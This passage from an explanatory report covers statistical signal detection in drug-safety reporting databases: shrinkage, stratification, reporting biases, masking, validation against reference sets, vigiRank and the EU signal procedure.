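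Fitting the prior also takes a lot of data. The FDA's table has millions of cells, and *openEBGM* (Canida and Ihrie, 2017) is free software that compresses such tables to speed up the fitting. A list of AI incidents might have only a few hundred pairs, which would leave the prior's five numbers very uncertain, so the IC's fixed prior would be safer.

### Adjusting for age, sex and year

Shrinkage does not correct a wrong expected count. In Norén's data, 257 of the 690 reports of sudden infant death syndrome named the live oral polio vaccine. The expected count based on the whole database is about 9, so the ratio is 29 and the IC is 4.78. With so many reports, shrinkage barely changes the ratio. But the expected count is too low because only babies die of sudden infant death syndrome and the vaccine goes mostly to babies and small children, while most of the other reports in the database are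 about adults.

The remedy is stratification. Analysts divide the reports into groups, work out an expected count within each group, and add up the results:

E = sum over groups of (drug's reports in the group × event's reports in the group / all reports in the group)

With Norén's seven age groups, the expected count rises from 9 to about 111. The ratio falls to 2.3 and the IC to 1.19.

Even that remainder is weak evidence against the vaccine. One age group runs from two months to four years, but these deaths are concentrated in the first few months of life, when babies also receive their vaccinations. Narrower groups might remove more of the excess. Another 25 reports gave no age. The formula expected only 0.17 in that group because it mixes babies with adults. Missing ages are common, which limits what stratification can do.

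Sex can distort a count in a similar way. If a disease that affects only men accounts for 1% of all reports, it may account for 2% of the reports about men. A drug that only men take would then have twice the expected number of reports of that disease, even if it caused none of the cases. Calendar year also matters because reporting habits change, and a drug launched in 2010 has no reports from the 1990s. *Adverse Events Associated With the Use of Sipuleucel-T*, a study of a prostate cancer treatment, calculated EBGM from FDA reports, adjusting for ten age bands, unknown age and the year the FDA received each report.

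Adjusting for many variables at once can leave most groups empty. Norén calculated that sex, age, country and quarter of the year would together create 324,000 groups, of which only about 30,000 contained any reports. Calculating a separate IC in each group and averaging them would also bring back the problem of small counts, so Norén adds up the expected counts first and then calculates one IC. Norén suggests screening the database with little or no adjustment, then adjusting the pairs that stand out. This would miss pairs that stand out only after adjustment, for instance when a drug goes mainly to people who rarely have the event.

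### Millions of comparisons

Because of the problem of multiple comparisons, even a test with a 2.5% chance of a false alarm would produce about 500,000 false alarms if an analyst applied it to 20 million unrelated pairs.

Shrinkage helps most with pairs that have very low expected counts, and most pairs do. Among a million unrelated pairs with an expected count of 0.033, about 32,000 would get at least one report by chance, giving them an observed-to-expected ratio of 30 or more. Hardly any would have an IC025 above 0, since that takes at least three reports. With an expected count of 0.1, about 155 in a million would have an IC025 above 0.

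The protection against false flags weakens as the expected count grows. A pair with 10 expected reports needs 18 for a flag, and an unrelated pair would reach that 1.4% of the time. Ten thousand unrelated pairs with 10 expected reports each would therefore produce almost as many false flags as a million with 0.1 expected. For very large counts, the false-flag rate approaches 2.5%. Repeating the screen every quarter gives unrelated pairs more opportunities to be flagged by chance, a problem that sequential tests address.

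In Norén's scan of the WHO database, about 81,000 of the 607,000 pairs with at least one report had an IC025 above 0. If all 607,000 had been unrelated and each had had a 2.5% chance of a flag, about 15,000 would have been flagged. So chance probably explains only a minority of the flags. The rest reflect real patterns in the data, which could be side effects but could equally come from the patients' diseases, their other drugs or the habits of the people who report.

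Statisticians can control false alarms from chance more formally. Tan and colleagues warn that the PRR, the ROR and the original IC method may all fail to limit the false discovery rate, the share of flags that are false. They describe a likelihood ratio test that scores every event for a drug by how strongly the reports favour an excess over no excess, and keeps the highest score. A computer then assigns the drug's reports to events at random, in the proportions found in the whole database, and repeats this many times. The real highest score counts as a signal only if it exceeds the highest scores from nearly all of these random versions. The test accounts for the number of events tested, but it can't distinguish a side effect from a symptom of the disease.

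People still have to narrow down the pairs that pass the statistical test, using medical priorities and a search of the literature. When Bate and colleagues applied the IC to one quarterly update, 1,004 pairs from a huge table passed. Of these, 307 involved potentially serious reactions, and 53 of those concerned new drugs. Only 12 of these 53 were missing from the standard reference works the team checked.

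### The cost of waiting

Shrinkage delays the detection of rare events. Suppose a new drug has 20 reports, and two of them mention an event that normally appears in 1 in 20,000 reports. The expected count is 0.001, and the chance of two or more such reports is about 1 in 2 million. Even so, IC025 is about −0.3, below the usual threshold of zero, so the event isn't flagged until a third report arrives. If these reports arrive every four months, more patients take the drug during the four-month delay.

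Norén considers missed problems worse than false leads, since a missed problem never reaches a reviewer. But reviewers have limited time, and each false lead may keep them from reviewing a real one. This is a good reason to have people read individual reports of certain serious conditions regardless of the ratio, as EMA does.

The delay isn't always important. Doctors have known since about 1986 that the blood-pressure drug captopril causes coughing, and Norén describes a reconstruction in which the IC would have flagged the pair in 1981. That is only one well-known side effect tested in hindsight, but routine screening has also found problems that were new at the time, which is better evidence. *Bayesian confidence propagation neural network* (2007) lists glaucoma in patients taking the epilepsy drug topiramate, and withdrawal symptoms in newborns whose mothers took certain antidepressants.

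Analysts can also choose a weaker prior. Norén's 2005 revision of the IC halved the weight of the prior and calculated the interval more accurately. The two changes removed 3,532 flags and added 616. The new flags included 84 drug-reaction pairs in which the drug had only three reports in total, all of the same reaction, which is what an early warning about a new drug might look like.

Norén suggests that smaller databases may need an even weaker prior. If analysts added 0.1 to each count instead of 0.5, two reports would be enough for a flag when the expected count was below about 0.17. For an unrelated pair with an expected count of 0.1, the chance of a false flag would then rise from about 1 in 6,500 to about 1 in 210. That might be acceptable in a collection with a few hundred pairs, where it would add one or two false alarms, but in a table with 20 million pairs it would produce more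 false alarms than reviewers could handle.

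## Which reporting habits create false signals or hide real ones?

Shrinkage and confidence intervals help analysts account for chance, which matters less as reports accumulate. More reports don't reduce the bias from reporting habits. If doctors are three times as likely to report a reaction after one drug as after any other, a million reports will give the same wrong ratio as a thousand, with a narrower confidence interval around it.

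### Publicity, warnings and lawsuits

In 1998 *The Lancet* published a paper, now retracted as fraudulent, that linked the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) to autism. *Charting and Sidestepping the Pitfalls of Disproportionality Analysis* (Fusaroli, Sartori and colleagues, 2025) traced the effect in VigiBase. Up to 1998 the database held one report of autism after the vaccine, against an expected 0.03. For 1999 it held 42, against an expected 0.4. That gives an IC025 of about 5, compared with 2.2 for diclofenac and anaphylaxis, although the vaccine doesn't cause autism. This is an extreme case of notoriety bias. Reports of autism after other vaccines also rose.

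Warnings about real side effects also prompt reports, which is one form of stimulated reporting. *Stimulated Reporting* (Hoffman, Demakas and colleagues, 2014) describes several cases. Three out of four Italian warnings increased reporting. After an FDA alert on the cholesterol drug cerivastatin, reports of severe muscle breakdown rose sharply for the whole statin group, to which it belongs. In Australia, media stories about sleepwalking and amnesia after taking a sleeping pill raised the reporting odds ratios.

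Most of this research looked at one drug or one group of drugs, so it can't show how typical the effect is. Hoffman and colleagues instead compared reports before and after FDA alerts for 100 drugs. For 43 of these drugs, they had enough earlier data to also test a sham alert, dated five quarters before the real one. Total reports rose by at least half in the short term after 7 of the real alerts and 7 of the sham ones.

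The results for the specific reactions named in the alerts are odder. Over the longer term, reports of these reactions rose by at least half after 17 of 61 real alerts and after 33 of the 61 sham ones. The year after each sham alert was the year just before the FDA acted, when reports were probably climbing and may have prompted it to act. That is a likelier explanation for the difference than warnings suppressing reports. The study also left out any pair with fewer than five reports in the quarter before the alert. This rule would have excluded MMR and autism, and publicity can distort pairs with almost no earlier reports the most.

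*Existence of Notoriety Bias in FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS) Database*, a smaller analysis of 31 drugs, also found little change on average. After an FDA alert or label change, the ROR rose for 14 drugs and fell for 17. The paper concludes that notoriety bias doesn't exist in FAERS. That is too strong, because the average could also be near zero if most warnings had little effect on reporting and a few had a very large one, which is probably the case.

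Advertising by injury lawyers may also prompt extra reports. *Does Attorney Advertising Stimulate Adverse Event Reporting* (2020) compared 412,901 FAERS reports on 28 groups of drugs with a year of the lawyers' television and other advertising. According to Schachtman Law's *Lawsuit Industry Advertising Indirectly Stimulates Adverse Event Reporting*, reporting rose with FDA safety actions and Google searches but not with the advertisements, even allowing for a delay of up to two months.

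Lawsuits can create false signals. VigiBase has 886 reports of anhedonia, the inability to feel pleasure, after the chemotherapy drug docetaxel, against an expected 101. Most arrived in 2018 and 2019, and 95% of the reports from those years list the same seven complaints, including hair loss, emotional distress and "injury". Only six other reports in the database have that combination. Fusaroli and colleagues suspect that the reports came from a single court case. When they removed every report with all seven complaints, 67 anhedonia reports remained against an expected 97, and docetaxel was no longer flagged for anhedonia.

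A news story usually leaves no such pattern. As the example of three drugs and liver failure showed, the counts can be the same whether a drug is dangerous or a story has made doctors report more, so no formula can tell the two apart from the counts. AI incident collections that depend on news coverage have the same weakness.

Information from outside the table, especially dates, can help. An analyst who knows when the first headline appeared can calculate the ratio from earlier reports only, and *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* recommends following the ratio over time. But a sudden jump can have causes other than publicity. Harpaz, DuMouchel and colleagues (2022), in *Signaling COVID-19 Vaccine Adverse Events*, describe a steep rise in the scores for myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, in May 2021. Vaccination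 in the US was then opening to younger people, and young men have the highest risk of this reaction.

### New drugs and duplicate reports

In the 1980s J. C. P. Weber noticed that British reports on new anti-inflammatory drugs peaked around the end of the second year on the market and then declined. Researchers still list this Weber effect among the biases of FAERS, but they disagree about how much it matters there now. Hoffman and colleagues cite newer work in which it was weaker, and suspect that doctors and regulators now take reporting more seriously. *Severe cutaneous adverse reactions to drugs* also treats it as a minor problem, but relies on other research and doesn't test for the effect.

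The dispute matters more for raw counts than for ratios. If doctors report every problem with a new drug more often by the same factor, that factor cancels and the ROR stays the same. But the ROR can shift when novelty changes the mix of reports. Suppose a drug gets 10 reports of liver failure and 990 of milder problems in its first year, then 10 and 240 in its tenth because doctors no longer report the rashes. Its yearly ROR for liver failure will have quadrupled without any change in the drug. Comparing it with drugs of a similar age would remove some of this distortion.

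Duplicates arise because several people, such as a doctor, a relative and the manufacturer, can report the same case. If every report in the Dutch data had arrived twice, the ROR for diclofenac and anaphylaxis would still be 10.8, but its 95% interval would narrow from 7.1–16.5 to 8.0–14.5. Usually some reports are duplicated more than others, which changes the ROR too. Many copies of one case can create a flag for that drug and raise the expected count of the same event for every other drug.

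Software looks for duplicates either by applying fixed rules, such as matching age, sex, drug and date, or by estimating how likely it is that two reports describe the same patient. The Italian and Swedish review warns that neither approach is an accepted standard and that some duplicates will probably get past both. Someone therefore has to read the reports behind a flagged signal, which is practical only when there are few of them.

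### When the illness causes the event

Insulin and ischaemic stroke, the kind caused by a blocked artery in the brain, are another example of confounding by indication, like diuretics and heart failure. VigiBase has 167 reports of the pair against an expected 114, but diabetes itself makes strokes more likely. When Fusaroli and colleagues restrict the analysis to reports that give diabetes as the reason for treatment, there are 81 against an expected 166, so the excess disappears.

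The remaining reports still show a small excess of strokes with insulin. Doctors give insulin only for diabetes, so those patients had diabetes too, but the reporters left out the reason for treatment, which limits this remedy.

Reports sometimes list the illness a drug treats as a side effect of the drug. Lanadelumab treats hereditary angioedema, an inherited disorder that causes attacks of swelling, and the database has 1,707 reports listing that disorder as a reaction to the drug, against an expected 0.6. A computer can't dismiss these at a glance as a doctor can. Other medicines a patient takes can also create false signals. Cough is reported slightly more often than expected with the blood-pressure drug hydrochlorothiazide because many patients also take an ACE inhibitor, a type of drug known to cause coughing. The excess disappears when the ACE inhibitor reports are removed.

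*Reducing the noise in signal detection of adverse drug reactions* tested PRRs calculated within one therapeutic area, so that a drug is compared only with others for the same illness. It also notes that earlier attempts to change the comparator, mostly for vaccines, missed more real reactions. Tisagenlecleucel, a cell therapy for leukaemia, shows how that can happen. It has 70 reports of anaemia against an expected 23. Leukaemia causes anaemia, so Fusaroli and colleagues kept only reports on leukaemia patients, which left 33 reports against an expected 36. But three drugs associated with anaemia supply a third of that smaller comparator. The therapy may not cause anaemia, or its effect may be hidden because the comparison drugs cause it too.

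Restricting the analysis to serious reports can also hide a real signal. The cancer drug pembrolizumab can damage the heart, and it has 359 reports of heart failure against an expected 152. Among serious reports only, it has 261 against an expected 291. Most reports on cancer patients count as serious, so the restriction removes few of this drug's reports. It removes many mild reports on other drugs, so heart failure makes up a larger share of the reports that remain for those drugs, which raises the expected count.

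### Masking

In masking, one product supplies so many reports of an event that the expected count rises and another product's signal disappears. Pariente, Didailler and colleagues (2010), in *A potential competition bias in the detection of safety signals*, call it competition bias. An invented database of 10,000 reports shows how it works:

| | All reports | Reports of the event | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
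| Drug A | 1,000 | 20 | 2% |
| Dominant drug | 6,000 | 300 | 5% |
| All other drugs | 3,000 | 30 | 1% |

Drug A looks safer than average when compared with all other drugs. The event appears in 2% of A's reports and in 330 of the other drugs' 9,000 reports, or 3.7%, so A's PRR is 2 / 3.7, or 0.55. Without the dominant drug, the event appears in 30 of the remaining 3,000 comparator reports, or 1%, and A's PRR is 2.0.

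With the dominant drug removed, A's chi-squared value is about 6, so the pair now passes the Evans criteria. Its ROR interval, 1.1 to 3.6, would also satisfy the EU's conditions on the ratio and the number of reports. The information component would still narrowly fail to flag the pair, with an IC025 of about −0.1.

Waiting for more data wouldn't help, because ten times as many reports in every row would still give a PRR of 0.55. The dominant drug may have so many reports because it causes the event and is widely used, even without rumours or lawsuits.

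A dominant drug can also exaggerate signals for other drugs. If it had 6,000 reports and none mentioned the event, the comparator's share would fall to 0.33% and A's PRR would be 6.0. Fusaroli and colleagues call this background dilution. A large number of reports on one product can therefore hide some signals and exaggerate others at the same time.

Fusaroli and colleagues give a real case of masking that lasted for years. The FDA approved the antidepressant venlafaxine in 1993, but the signal for severe muscle breakdown became visible only in 2010. Statins are a well-known cause of this reaction and now account for 43% of the reports of it in VigiBase. In 2003, venlafaxine had 15 reports of muscle breakdown against an expected 23. When the researchers removed the statin reports of the reaction, the 2003 figures became 14 reports against an expected 6, so the signal could have appeared seven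 years earlier.

*Glucocorticoid-centered drug spectrum of non-jaw osteonecrosis*, a 2026 study of bone death in the FDA's data, measured masking with 34 control drugs used as examples of no effect. Their median ROR should have been near 1 but was 0.16. With masking this strong, a drug that made bone death five times as likely could still have had an ROR below 1. Removing the reports on certain osteoporosis drugs and an HIV drug that had been the subject of lawsuits raised the median to 0.38. Removing steroid reports as well raised it to 0.44. These steps removed more than half a million reports, but most of the controls still had RORs below 1 because many smaller signals together continued to raise the expected count.

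### Taking the mask off

Removing the dominant product works when an analyst knows which one it is. In a database with thousands of products, each event can have a different masker or several at once, and nobody can try every combination. DuMouchel and Harpaz proposed a more automatic method in 2012, the regression-adjusted gamma-Poisson shrinker (RGPS). For each event it works roughly like this:

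1. The software calculates ordinary ratios for all products and picks out those with a high ratio for the event.
2. It fits a logistic regression, a model that estimates how the chance of a report mentioning the event depends on which of those products the report names, with separate baselines for groups of patients defined by age and sex.
3. It uses the model to work out a new expected count for the product under study, adjusted for the other products.
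4. It shrinks the ratio of observed to expected reports, as the older method does.

In the invented database, the regression would attribute a rate of 5% to the dominant drug and find a background rate of about 1%. Drug A's expected count would then be about 10 instead of 35, so its 20 reports would be about twice the expected number. If the two drugs often appeared in the same reports, the regression couldn't separate their effects and would lower the ratio of both. The regression also gives some protection against errors like the one with hydrochlorothiazide and cough.

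Harpaz and colleagues applied RGPS to the 1.6 million reports that VAERS held on 1 October 2021. Nearly half of the reports concerned COVID-19 vaccines and had arrived within 39 weeks. The researchers compared RGPS scores for seven events with EBGM, the score from the older shrinkage method. For both mRNA vaccines, from Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna, the RGPS score was higher on average for every event, by about 40% for facial paralysis and about 230% for shingles. The researchers chose these seven events for their strong masking, so they are not a fair sample. Six of the eight authors worked for Oracle, which supplies the software.

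The maskers changed as reports came in. For myocarditis, the strongest in May 2021 were smallpox vaccines, which are a known cause. By October the two mRNA vaccines were also masking each other. To check this, the authors removed the suspected maskers and recalculated the ordinary scores. For Moderna's vaccine and myocarditis in October, they found:

| Reports removed | PRR | EBGM |
|---|---|---|
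| None | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Pfizer-BioNTech | 5.0 | 2.1 |
| Pfizer-BioNTech and smallpox | 8.1 | 2.4 |

Both scores rise, which supports the diagnosis, but they give different sizes for the effect, probably mainly because the expected count behind EBGM includes the vaccine's own reports. Without the Pfizer-BioNTech reports, Moderna's vaccine accounts for about a quarter of the database. Even if every remaining myocarditis report named it, its ratio of observed to expected reports could be no higher than about 4 before adjustment for age and sex. The RGPS score for the pair was above 5. A very common product partly masks its own signal, and removing competing products' reports doesn't fix that.

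Myocarditis is a confirmed side effect listed on the vaccines' labels. But unmasking can also strengthen a signal that is probably false. Pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, had an average RGPS score of about 7 for both vaccines, more than twice the average EBGM for Pfizer-BioNTech's. Yet Harpaz and colleagues cite one large study that found no increased risk for the mRNA vaccines and another that found none for Pfizer-BioNTech's. COVID-19 makes such clots far more likely, which may explain some of the reports. RGPS adjusts for the other vaccines in a database but not for an epidemic happening at the same time.

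The FDA considered a new tool of this kind but kept its usual method. Wiseman (2026) criticized that decision before a US Senate subcommittee in *Consequences of underestimated statistical safety signals, potential risks and suspected adverse reactions*.

### How common masking is

Harpaz and colleagues counted 1,330 of the 265,987 vaccine-event pairs in VAERS (0.5%) as masked. They called a pair masked if the lower end of its RGPS interval was above 1, the lower end of its interval from the older shrinkage method was not, and the two intervals did not overlap. The proportion was 2.3% for COVID-19 vaccines and 0.3% for other vaccines.

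Masking could still matter despite the 0.5% figure, because most of those pairs have no real link to hide. The share of real side effects that are masked would be more useful. *A stratification method based on clustering* tries to estimate something close to this for Chinese reports, where two antibiotics supply more than a tenth of the data. It counts a side effect as masked whenever the drug's label lists it and the IC doesn't flag it. That must overstate masking, since a listed side effect can also go unflagged because it is rare or because nobody reports it.

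Reports connected to lawsuits can both create and hide signals. *FDA Officials Explain When Litigation Can Impact Drug Safety Signals* (Brennan, 2019) describes how Monica Muñoz and Gerald Dal Pan of the FDA screened FAERS with and without these reports. The two screens produced 209,198 flags between them, and 90% appeared in both. About 4%, or more than 8,000, appeared only when the lawsuit reports were removed, most often for kidney disease. The remaining 6% or so appeared only when the reports were included, often for vague events such as "injury" and "pain". Lawsuit reports therefore created somewhat more flags than they hid. Muñoz and Dal Pan were replying to a study of two drugs in which lawyers' reports had barely affected the known signals.

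Of the 27,918 reports for metoclopramide, a drug that speeds up stomach emptying, 65% came from litigation. If none of those reports mention a side effect other than the one at issue in the lawsuits, they cut that side effect's PRR to about a third, just as extra reports of stomach bleeding would lower the ratio for diclofenac and anaphylaxis. Removing other products would not correct this, so an analyst has to identify and remove the lawsuit reports.

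Narrow comparators make masking more likely. *Age-stratified safety signal mining of ADHD medications in pediatric populations* compared drugs for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder with one another, and methylphenidate supplied 51% of the reports. The study then repeated the analysis using reports on all children's medicines as the comparator. Methylphenidate still had no strong signal, so its large share of the ADHD drug reports did not explain the lack of one. The paper considers serious masking uncommon in large databases and mainly a problem for rarely reported events. This is somewhat reassuring for FAERS, but less so for a small collection in which one popular product supplies half the reports.

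## How often are the statistical signals right?

Researchers test a screening rule on a reference set, a collection of drug and event pairs that includes some known or believed to be real side effects and others with no known link. Sensitivity is the share of the real side effects that the rule flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are real. Some studies also measure how long before a side effect's actual discovery the rule would have flagged it.

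Precision depends heavily on the share of pairs that are real side effects. Suppose a rule flags 70% of real pairs and 10% of false ones. In a reference set with 100 of each, it produces 70 correct flags and 10 false ones, a precision of 88%. In a database of 10,000 pairs where only 1 in 100 is real, it produces 70 correct flags and 990 false ones, a precision of 7%.

Many evaluations therefore use the area under the curve (AUC), which depends on neither the mix nor the threshold. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen real side effect gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false pair. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1.

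### The trouble with well-known reactions

Well-known side effects are the easiest to collect for a reference set, but they can make a method look better than it is. *Zoo or Savannah?* (Norén, Caster and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of the swine flu vaccine Pandemrix and narcolepsy, a disorder that makes people fall asleep suddenly. VigiBase held 752 reports of the pair by June 2014, but only three on 17 August 2010, when the Swedish regulator made its suspicion public. Almost any method would flag 752 reports, so a test on the 2014 data doesn't show which methods would have flagged the pair in 2010.

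Harpaz, Odgers and colleagues (2014), in *A time-indexed reference standard of adverse drug reactions*, measured how much less accurate EBGM is when it has only early reports. They started with 975 safety changes that the FDA made to drug labels in 2013 and removed those that were vague or not really new, which left 62 drug-event pairs. They made 75 false pairs by recombining the same drugs and events. With FDA reports up to late 2013, EBGM had an AUC of 0.81. With only the reports available at the end of 2007, about five years before the label changes, the AUC was 0.70.

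At least half of these reactions would have gone unflagged even with the later data. The median EBGM of the real pairs was 1.65, and EB05, which is always lower than EBGM, usually has to reach 2 for a flag.

Well-known reactions can also make the wrong method win. Norén and colleagues compared IC025 with simply counting the reports on each pair, using VigiBase:

| Real side effects in the test | AUC of IC025 | AUC of the report count |
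|---|---|---|
| 16,811 established reactions, 2013 data | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| 264 emerging reactions, 2004 data | 0.74 | 0.71 |

Counting reports worked better than the ratio for established reactions, perhaps because people report what they already expect. The ratio did slightly better for emerging reactions. IC025 did worse on established reactions than on emerging ones. One possible reason is that product information lists many common complaints, such as headaches, which may not stand out for any one drug.

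No reference set is entirely reliable. The FDA can add a reaction to a label on reasonable evidence, without proof, and a drug-reaction pair classed as false may turn out to be real. Checking signals against labels is also partly circular, because a statistical flag can start the investigation that leads the FDA to add the reaction.

### How much time EudraVigilance could have gained

EMA's *Validation of statistical signal detection procedures in eudravigilance post-authorization data* (2010) tested the older European rule, which required three reports and a PRR interval above 1. It checked when the rule would have flagged each of 405 important reactions that regulators had added to the product information of 191 medicines between September 2003 and March 2007.

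The rule would have flagged 217 of the 405 reactions (54%) before regulators raised the problem by other means, and another 79 afterwards. It never flagged the remaining 109 (27%) during the study. The early flags came an average of 2.45 years ahead of regulators. The average gain across all 405 reactions is about 1.3 years, counting the other 188 as zero, and it assumes that reviewers would have acted on each flag promptly.

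The rule also produced 1,561 flags that needed further assessment, or 7.2 for every problem caught early. About 14% of the assessments would have led to an earlier discovery. Precision could be somewhat higher, since some of the other flags may have been real reactions that regulators were already dealing with or had yet to confirm.

The researchers found a clear explanation for 111 of the 188 reactions that the rule caught late or missed. EMA concluded that statistical screening should supplement the established methods, not replace them.

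### Choosing a threshold matters more than choosing a statistic

PROTECT, a European research consortium of regulators, companies and universities, compared 15 screening rules based on five disproportionality statistics. It calculated the flags for 220 products month by month in seven databases. Four of these belonged to drug companies, one was national and two were international.

No rule was best everywhere. Sensitivity and precision depended heavily on the threshold, but the choice of statistic made little difference to the achievable trade-off between them. An analyst who wants EBGM's conservative flagging can get much the same trade-off from the PRR by using a stricter threshold. *Advancing regulatory science, advancing regulatory practice*, which summarises the project, therefore recommends choosing a statistic that is easy to use and interpret. The threshold should depend on how early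 an organisation wants its flags and how many its staff can check.

Precision fell as products aged under every rule tested. A likely reason is that regulators find most real reactions in the early years, while chance and bias keep producing flags. The same rule also performed differently across databases, although switching between two rules had similar effects in each one. Anyone applying an existing threshold to a new kind of database, such as one of AI incidents, would have to test it there.

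EMA's researchers also tested stricter thresholds. Raising the minimum from three reports to five removed 25% of the false flags but also 12% of the early detections. At those rates, the 2010 results would have included about 26 fewer early detections, and each remaining one would have taken about 6.3 assessments instead of 7.2. Requiring a higher PRR missed more real reactions, so EMA prefers to limit false flags by requiring more reports.

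More data had only a small effect. Candore and Monzon found that sensitivity rose slightly after EU law began to require companies to submit non-serious reports too, but the share of flags that matched known reactions stayed the same.

### The OMOP experiments

The Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership (OMOP), a collaboration between the FDA, industry and academics, built one of the most widely used reference sets. It has 165 real and 234 false drug-event pairs, all involving liver injury, kidney injury, heart attack or bleeding in the upper gut. When researchers used the set to test methods on the FDA's voluntary reports, the routine methods separated real from false pairs reasonably well, and methods that adjust for confounding and masking did better.

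This seems to contradict PROTECT because the two tests compared different kinds of methods. PROTECT compared statistics that use much the same counts, while the better methods in the OMOP test also used other information in the reports, such as the patient's other drugs. Those methods may not keep their advantage for new side effects, because the OMOP reactions were already well known. Norén and colleagues point out that a simple count of reports can beat disproportionality when the test uses well-known reactions.

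Most of OMOP's own experiments searched health records and insurance claims instead of voluntary reports. *Methods for drug safety signal detection*, a systematic review, gives AUCs for these experiments from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.81. The highest came from a self-controlled design, which compares the same patients before and after they start a drug.

Even that result may be too favourable. Doctors avoid giving the painkiller naproxen to patients who have recently had a bleed, so bleeding is unusually rare just before a first prescription. Norén and colleagues show this pattern in British records and warn that it exaggerates the contrast with the bleeding rate afterwards. Doctors wouldn't take this precaution against a reaction that nobody suspected yet, so the contrast wouldn't be exaggerated in this way.

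### Adding the quality of the reports

Disproportionality counts a vague report as heavily as a detailed one. In 2014 the Uppsala Monitoring Centre replaced it in routine screening with vigiRank, a model that estimates the probability that a pair is an emerging signal. Besides whether the pair is reported disproportionately, vigiRank uses:

- the number of well-documented reports
- the number of reports from the last three years
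- the number of reports with a written account of the case
- the number of countries where the pair is reported more than expected

The centre's researchers fitted the model to the 264 emerging reactions described above, giving each additional report less weight so that high report counts wouldn't dominate. Scores range from 0.011 to 0.34. A pair with a raised ratio and nothing else scores only 0.023. On the historical data, vigiRank had an AUC of 0.775, against 0.736 for IC025.

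Caster, Sandberg and colleagues (2017), in *vigiRank for statistical signal detection in pharmacovigilance*, then checked how it did in real use. They counted how many pairs involving new drugs went from a first review to a signal that the centre sent to WHO's member countries:

| | vigiRank, 2014 | IC025, 2009–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| First reviews | 194 | 1,592 |
| In-depth assessments | 18 | 215 |
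| Signals | 6 (3.1%) | 19 (1.2%) |

The improvement is large but is based on six signals, and with five it would not have been statistically significant. The two periods also differed in staff and procedure. Reviewers using vigiRank started with the highest scores and worked down, whereas those using the IC looked at every pair whose IC025 had just risen above 0. Ranking pairs by IC025 might also have done better than 1.2%. Caster and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain part of the gain and ask for independent confirmation. Even with vigiRank, 97% of first reviews didn't lead to a signal.

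### Comparing a product with its own past

Ratios can't reveal a factory fault that makes all of a drug's side effects more common by the same proportion. They also respond slowly to a sudden rise in reports, because analysts usually calculate them from all the reports received so far. If a drug and a side effect have been reported together twice a month for ten years, a month with 12 such reports adds only 5% to the total.

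Pinheiro, Candore and colleagues (2017), in *An algorithm to detect unexpected increases in frequency of reports*, describe a method that EMA developed for such cases. For each drug and event, it works like this:

1. A regression uses the counts from the previous six months to forecast this month's count, with a confidence interval.
2. The software raises an alert if the actual count is above the interval and reaches a minimum of three or five reports.
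3. If at least four of the six earlier months had no reports, the software skips the forecast and applies only the minimum.

In a test, the software detected 8 of 13 past problems. It found all 5 quality defects and 2 of 3 cases of abuse or misuse, but only 1 of 5 medication errors. One of the defects was the 2008 contamination of the blood thinner heparin. The software found the defects from reports of harm, without using any terms for a faulty product. This is useful because a patient who reacts to a bad batch may not know that the batch is the problem.

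The tradeoff was a lot of false alarms. At best, 1.29% of the alerts, or about 1 in 78, matched one of the past problems. The timing rule was also lenient, since an alert counted even if it came up to six months after EMA had logged the problem.

Comparing a drug with its own past has weaknesses that a ratio doesn't. If sales double, the number of reports will probably double too and may set off an alert, though the ratio would stay the same. And if a drug has caused liver failure at a steady rate since its launch, there is no rise to detect, so only a comparison with other drugs could reveal the problem.

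### Machine learning against the traditional methods

*Comparative Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Methods*, a systematic review by Duru, Ezeja and colleagues presented at a conference in May 2026, found 12 studies that tested both machine learning and traditional methods on voluntary reports. Machine learning did better in nine. Its sensitivity ranged from 43% to 100%, compared with 18% to 75% for the traditional methods. Its AUC ranged from 0.52 to 1.0, compared with 0.46 to 0.69. In one study, gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, detected four of five side effects within the first year, while the traditional methods detected none.

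Machine learning can use details that a two-by-two table leaves out, so some improvement is plausible. But the ranges come from different drugs and databases, and the review doesn't combine them into an average. The traditional method also did unusually badly in the study with the largest gap. Its AUC was 0.55, barely better than guessing, while gradient boosting's was 0.97. By comparison, EBGM, also a traditional method, reached 0.70 on the FDA's reports five years before the label changes.

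A model trained on established side effects may also learn what reports look like once a reaction is well known. A fairer test would leave out all reports made after the reaction was first suspected. It would also include a simple count of reports as a third method, which Norén and colleagues recommend for any such comparison.

### Weak studies and the READUS-PV guideline

Anyone can download the FDA's reports and calculate these ratios, and a rapidly growing number of academic papers do. According to *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, regulators don't notice most of these papers and later research doesn't corroborate them. Many present a ratio as proof that a drug causes harm, or use it to estimate how common a side effect is or to rank drugs by safety. The public files also leave out the written accounts of the cases, which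 reviewers need to judge whether the drug was responsible.

Some papers require several statistics to agree, to make their findings more convincing. *Cardiac arrhythmias associated with S1PRMs*, a study of drugs used mainly for multiple sclerosis, counts a signal only if the ROR, PRR, IC and EBGM all pass their thresholds. This reduces the number of chance findings, but all four statistics are calculated from the same reports, so requiring them to agree amounts to setting a stricter threshold. If publicity or the patients' illness has distorted the counts, all four can be wrong.

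An international group of researchers published the READUS-PV guideline in 2024 to improve how signal-detection studies are reported. Its checklist asks authors to explain their data, definitions and methods, and to interpret the results cautiously. Some studies have adopted it, including *Adverse event profile of fondaparinux sodium*, which examines a blood thinner. The checklist helps readers see more easily what the researchers did, but a study can follow all of it and still use a poor comparator.

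The fondaparinux study also checks its FDA results against Japanese reports and VigiAccess, the public version of VigiBase. The Japanese data are probably the more useful check, because VigiBase and the FDA's database overlap, so their agreement may partly come from counting the same patients twice.

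## How does a statistical signal become a confirmed drug risk?

After a computer flags a drug-event pair, people have to decide whether the drug is responsible. They read the reports, look for other evidence and, where they can, measure how often the event happens among people who took the drug. Most potential signals go no further than a reading of the reports.

### The EU procedure

In the EU the main decisions belong to EMA's safety committee, the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC). EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX* (2017) describes the procedure, and EMA's *Questions & answers on signal management* (2026) gives the current division of work:

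| Step | Who decides | Usual time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | EMA for medicines authorised EU-wide, national regulators for the rest | A check at least every 6 months, often monthly |
| Validation | Whoever found the signal | None given |
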